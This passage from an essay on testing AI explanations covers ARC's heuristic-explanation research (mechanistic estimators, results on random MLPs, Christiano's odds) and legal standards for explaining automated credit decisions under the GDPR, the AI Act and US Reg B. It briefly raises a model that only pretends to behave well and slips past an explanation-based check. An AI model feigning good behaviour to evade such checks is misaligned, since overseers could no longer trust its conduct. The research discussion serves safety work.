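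- takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs,
- has a squared error no larger than sampling would be expected to have with that many inputs, and
- is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

An explanation could meet this requirement by just stating the average output. ARC rules that out by adding a second input, c, which works like a question about the network. The estimator has to match sampling on average over random choices of c, and a short explanation can't contain the answers for every c.

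The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, illustrates the idea. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 out of 100 random ones do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator presumes 50% and changes its estimate only for the 100 numbers it has checked, so it stays almost exactly at 50%, which is the better answer. The Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved, implies that the even and odd cases balance about as well as coin tosses would.

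A mechanistic estimator that ignores sampling results can still be badly wrong. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, it probably outputs 1 on most others, but the estimator can't conclude this without an explanation of why. ARC is betting that such an explanation always exists.

Finding structure in a model helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

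The best results so far concern multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a refined form of cumulant propagation:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, which here are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
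2. Use a layer's weights to calculate the averages, variances and higher cumulants of the sums that reach its units.
3. Approximate what the units do to those sums, and ignore most cumulants above a chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer and report the average output.

For example, a unit that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another gets a sum with a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the unit replaces negative numbers with 0, we can calculate that its average output is about 0.40 without running any inputs.

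For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε² when the required precision is high enough. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and on average over random weights, and the method scales less well than sampling as layers are added. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

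This is a clear success on ARC's own test, but random networks have learned nothing, so the method needs no explanation π to point out learned structure in them. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained, though it had not solved the problem. In 2026 ARC announced that it had launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's algorithms, but the contest is also about random networks.

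The evidence on trained language models is older and less favourable. *Low probability estimation*, an account of research by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports on methods that used the internals of transformers with one to four layers to estimate the probability of rare outputs. These methods did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the model on chosen inputs.

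In the 2026 account, the ARC researcher admits that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem with structure, and writes that continued failure to find one it does would be "a huge red flag". Without such an example, nobody knows what an explanation π of a trained network would look like.

### Explanations that the estimator trusts

ARC's test doesn't require the estimator to check whether π is true. Unlike a proof verifier, the estimator may therefore have to rely on whoever wrote the explanation. ARC defends this with the example of a training procedure that tries many random networks and keeps an unusually unlucky one. A program that monitored the training could report the bad luck, but would have no short argument to prove it from the finished network.

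ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, using a second program that records each piece of structure as the network acquires it. The explanation's accuracy would then have to come from a guarantee about this second program. If the program took as long to run as the training itself, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

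Cryptography gives another reason to observe a network's training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. If training scrambled a network in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's researcher suggests that observing the training might get around this problem, but an outside inspector who receives only the finished weights could not observe it.

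### Two bets and a 10% chance

Paul Christiano, the 2022 paper's first author, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says the programme rests on two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is feasible. For it to be feasible, explaining a behaviour must not be much harder than training a network to produce it.

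His evidence for the riskier bet comes from the history of mathematics, where people have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, both by hand. If training can find far more complicated behaviours, a similar search might find their explanations. This gives some hope, but a model with trillions of parameters is far more complicated than anything mathematicians have explained.

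Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%, counting only success before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the programme fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten full-time staff are working on it.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans and published a series of posts on the obstacles. One obstacle is that an explanation of a language model has to take some facts as given because nobody can derive them, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in ordinary text. But the explanation might then also take as given that the model always behaves well when asked to. A model that was only pretending to behave well would pass without anyone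 finding out why it behaved as it did. Matolcsi also argued that an explanation of limited size has to leave most things out, and that nobody knew how to choose what to include.

Another ARC researcher conceded that any realistic application would face the problem of underivable facts, since real models learn from real data. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed since Matolcsi left. ARC had once been willing to take some logical facts as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, but it now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, an estimator should be able to predict from a chess program's structure how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than someone who plays out games to check.

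Under the new plan, an explanation may leave only facts about the outside world unexplained, preferably simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". It would be a very poor choice to assume that a particular model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would contain only the structure that the network had learned, and the estimator would deal with unimportant details by computing for longer.

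Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to Christiano's reply. The reply gives a principled reason for treating the two assumptions differently, but it makes the programme more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. It also depends on explaining learned computation in full, which ARC has yet to do for even one interesting case. ARC has spent very little time on real data.

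### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC's explanations are for an algorithm to use. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network it describes and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC chose this approach because it doesn't think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

If the programme succeeded, it would provide a pass mark that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how an explanation reads. A developer could use a passing explanation to calculate how often a model would do something dangerous. But a loan applicant who wanted to know why a bank's model had turned them down could not read such an explanation, and the test cannot grade the few sentences they could read.

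## What laws and standards require of an explanation

European and American law already entitle people to an explanation of some automated decisions, such as a loan refusal, even though researchers haven't agreed on how to test explanations. A court or regulator can reject an inadequate explanation. The legal texts give several clear grounds for rejection, but they don't specify how closely an explanation must match what the system did.

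### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects.

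The company told CK it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

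In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complete record of a network's arithmetic would therefore fail in court for much the same reason that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rejected it. A company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

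The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, so a court could reject a plausible story that doesn't match the system. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine if the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court did not require this in its answer, and noted only that a separate right lets people check their personal data. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see, so a judge may be able to check an explanation that its recipient can't.

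It is also unclear how much detail the explanation needs. Under the judgment, it must let people understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but is not binding. A bare list of factors might meet the judgment's wording but not the press release's.

### Article 86 and Annex IV of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes by relying on an AI system's output. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, as Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* explains. It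 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR still mostly governs fully automated refusals.

A court could reject an explanation that leaves out the AI system's role or the main elements of the decision, but it would have to decide for itself what "clear" and "meaningful" require. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A Polish newspaper article, Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI*, applies the right to an explanation to a refused loan and suggests that citing "internal criteria" may not be enough if the customer doesn't learn which facts were decisive and how to correct a mistake.

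Article 86 seems to have nothing to apply to before December 2027, although this is an inference from the dates and not a court's decision. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

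The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also limits how the Act applies to older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the new rules start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that keeps its 2027 scoring model unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

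The European Commission's *Annex IV* text covers the system as a whole. It lists what a provider must put in its technical documentation, which is for the authorities, not for applicants. The list includes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its parameters and the measures that help users interpret its output. An auditor could reject a file that omits any of these. The provider must also state how it measured the system's accuracy and include signed and dated test reports, but the annex does not require it to measure the accuracy of its account of the system's logic. Mahale's filing rule would supply that measurement, though no claim in that study passed the rule.

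Companies can fill this gap with material that looks more reliable than it is. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a post in an AI assurance newsletter, describes how feature-importance charts end up in compliance files. A standard LIME chart, for instance, doesn't show how far LIME's simpler model departs from the real one. The post recommends documenting each method's assumptions and the conditions under which it is reliable, which an auditor could at least check.

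### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law requires less but is more definite about what fails. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons. Under the regulation, quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to say that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The legislative history from 1976, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives examples of useful reasons, such as a recent change of employment. Examiners also reject reasons that don't fit the case. BankersOnline gives the example of "insufficient collateral" on an application for a loan that required none.

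In 2022 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. A circular from the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not tick reasons on a sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the case. The regulation itself still applies, but the bureau withdrew the first document in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second as withdrawn.

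The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary does not require any particular method of selecting the principal reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

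### Two voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which sets out what an explainable system should do:

- Explanation: it gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
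- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

The second and third principles correspond roughly to intelligibility and faithfulness, and NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Under the fourth principle, which has no equivalent in the credit rules, a bank's model trained only on people with salaries should flag a self-employed applicant instead of scoring them. But NIST sets no minimum level of accuracy or understanding, and the principles are voluntary.

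ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes methods of explaining AI systems and how these methods can serve the aims of different groups, from developers to end users. An auditor could use it to check whether a company had considered who needs an explanation and chosen a suitable method. It gives guidance on choosing methods, so the auditor couldn't use it to judge whether a particular explanation is accurate enough.

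### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants on four factors and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. One applicant gets 51.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Postcode | 9 | 17 | 11 |
| Total | 51 | 61 | 70 |

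The next table shows how several explanations would probably fare. The GDPR entries are for a fully automated decision, and the Article 86 entries are for a decision by a loan officer who relied on the score. The Article 86 entries are guesses, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

| What the bank writes | US rule | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
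| "Existing debts and time in current job." | Passes | Doubtful | Omits the AI's role |
| The formula and every step of the calculation | Fails unless it indicates the main reasons | Fails | Probably fails |
| "We used your income, debts, time in job and postcode. Without the debts, you would have passed." | Probably passes | A court could accept it | Omits the AI's role |
| "Our software scored you and a loan officer followed the score. The main reason was your debts." | Probably passes | Omits some of the data used | Probably passes |

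The bank could satisfy all three texts by combining the last two explanations, but the American rule would still let it choose which reasons to give. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on postcode (8) and debts (4). Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost the most on debts (10) and time in job (6). A notice that gives two reasons would therefore include the postcode only if the bank used the first comparison.

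The bank has a similar choice when it describes what would have changed the result. Suppose clearing the debts would have added 10 points and moving to another district would have added 11. Either would have been enough, so the bank can truthfully mention whichever it prefers.

### When the explainer has something to gain

The bank may prefer not to mention the postcode, because postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin and the applicant might complain of discrimination. If the bank names debts and time in job instead, it hasn't lied and has used an accepted method. The applicant sees only the notice, and can't tell that another accepted method would have identified the postcode or why the bank didn't use that method.

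In a 2023 talk, which Jessica Hullman recounts on a statistics blog, the machine learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished between cooperative and adversarial settings. The people giving and receiving an explanation both want it to be accurate in a cooperative setting, as when a developer is looking for a fault, but their interests differ in an adversarial one. A lender, for example, has little reason to reveal the smallest change that would have got a refused applicant approved. Attribution methods often disagree, and retraining a model slightly can change the results of a single method. A company can therefore find an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides something important. On this view, laws that guarantee a right to an explanation do not solve the problem.

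Explaining a model can be technically difficult even for people who want to explain it well. In the bank's table the points add up, so each factor's contribution is exact. SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, provably gives the correct contributions for models like this. If features interact, an exact account may need a separate term for every combination that matters. Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, and a short list of scores averages over all of them.

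Such laws still have some value. An applicant with no debts who is told that debts were the reason learns that the bank's records are wrong, even if the bank left out other reasons. The law also makes it risky for a bank to name a factor that its model never used. A regulator could further limit which reasons a bank can give by making it commit to one method of choosing them before it sees any applications. The bank could then no longer pick the most convenient reasons for each applicant, though it could still adopt a method that rarely names postcodes.

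### Deciding case by case

Lawyers might reply that the law has never needed a formal criterion. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute lists the right speed for all conditions. Judges decide case by case, and people learn from the decisions what is expected of them. The Court of Justice treats explanations in the same way. It left the Vienna court to decide whether telling CK how different data would have changed the result would be enough. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally let trade secrets override the right of access, because courts and authorities must weigh the two in each case.

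This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legal duty is empty without an exact threshold. But it works only if the court can examine what happened and hear from experts who would broadly agree about it. European courts and data protection authorities can demand the necessary information from the company, but agreement among experts is harder to get. The Vienna expert could list what CK needed because her score apparently came from a formula with a value for each factor. Two experts given the bank's table would agree on every number in it and could still disagree about the principal reasons. With a neural network, they might not agree on the numbers either, because they could choose different attribution methods. When doctors disagree about a patient's treatment, a court can ask what competent doctors would have done, but competent explainability experts use methods that give contradictory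 results.

Case law also develops slowly. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly. The Court of Justice did not give its interpretation until February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. A bank could replace its scoring model several times in that period. CK also had an obvious reason to complain, because the company's information contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a selective but believable explanation has no such warning, so most cases that reach court will probably concern visibly bad explanations.
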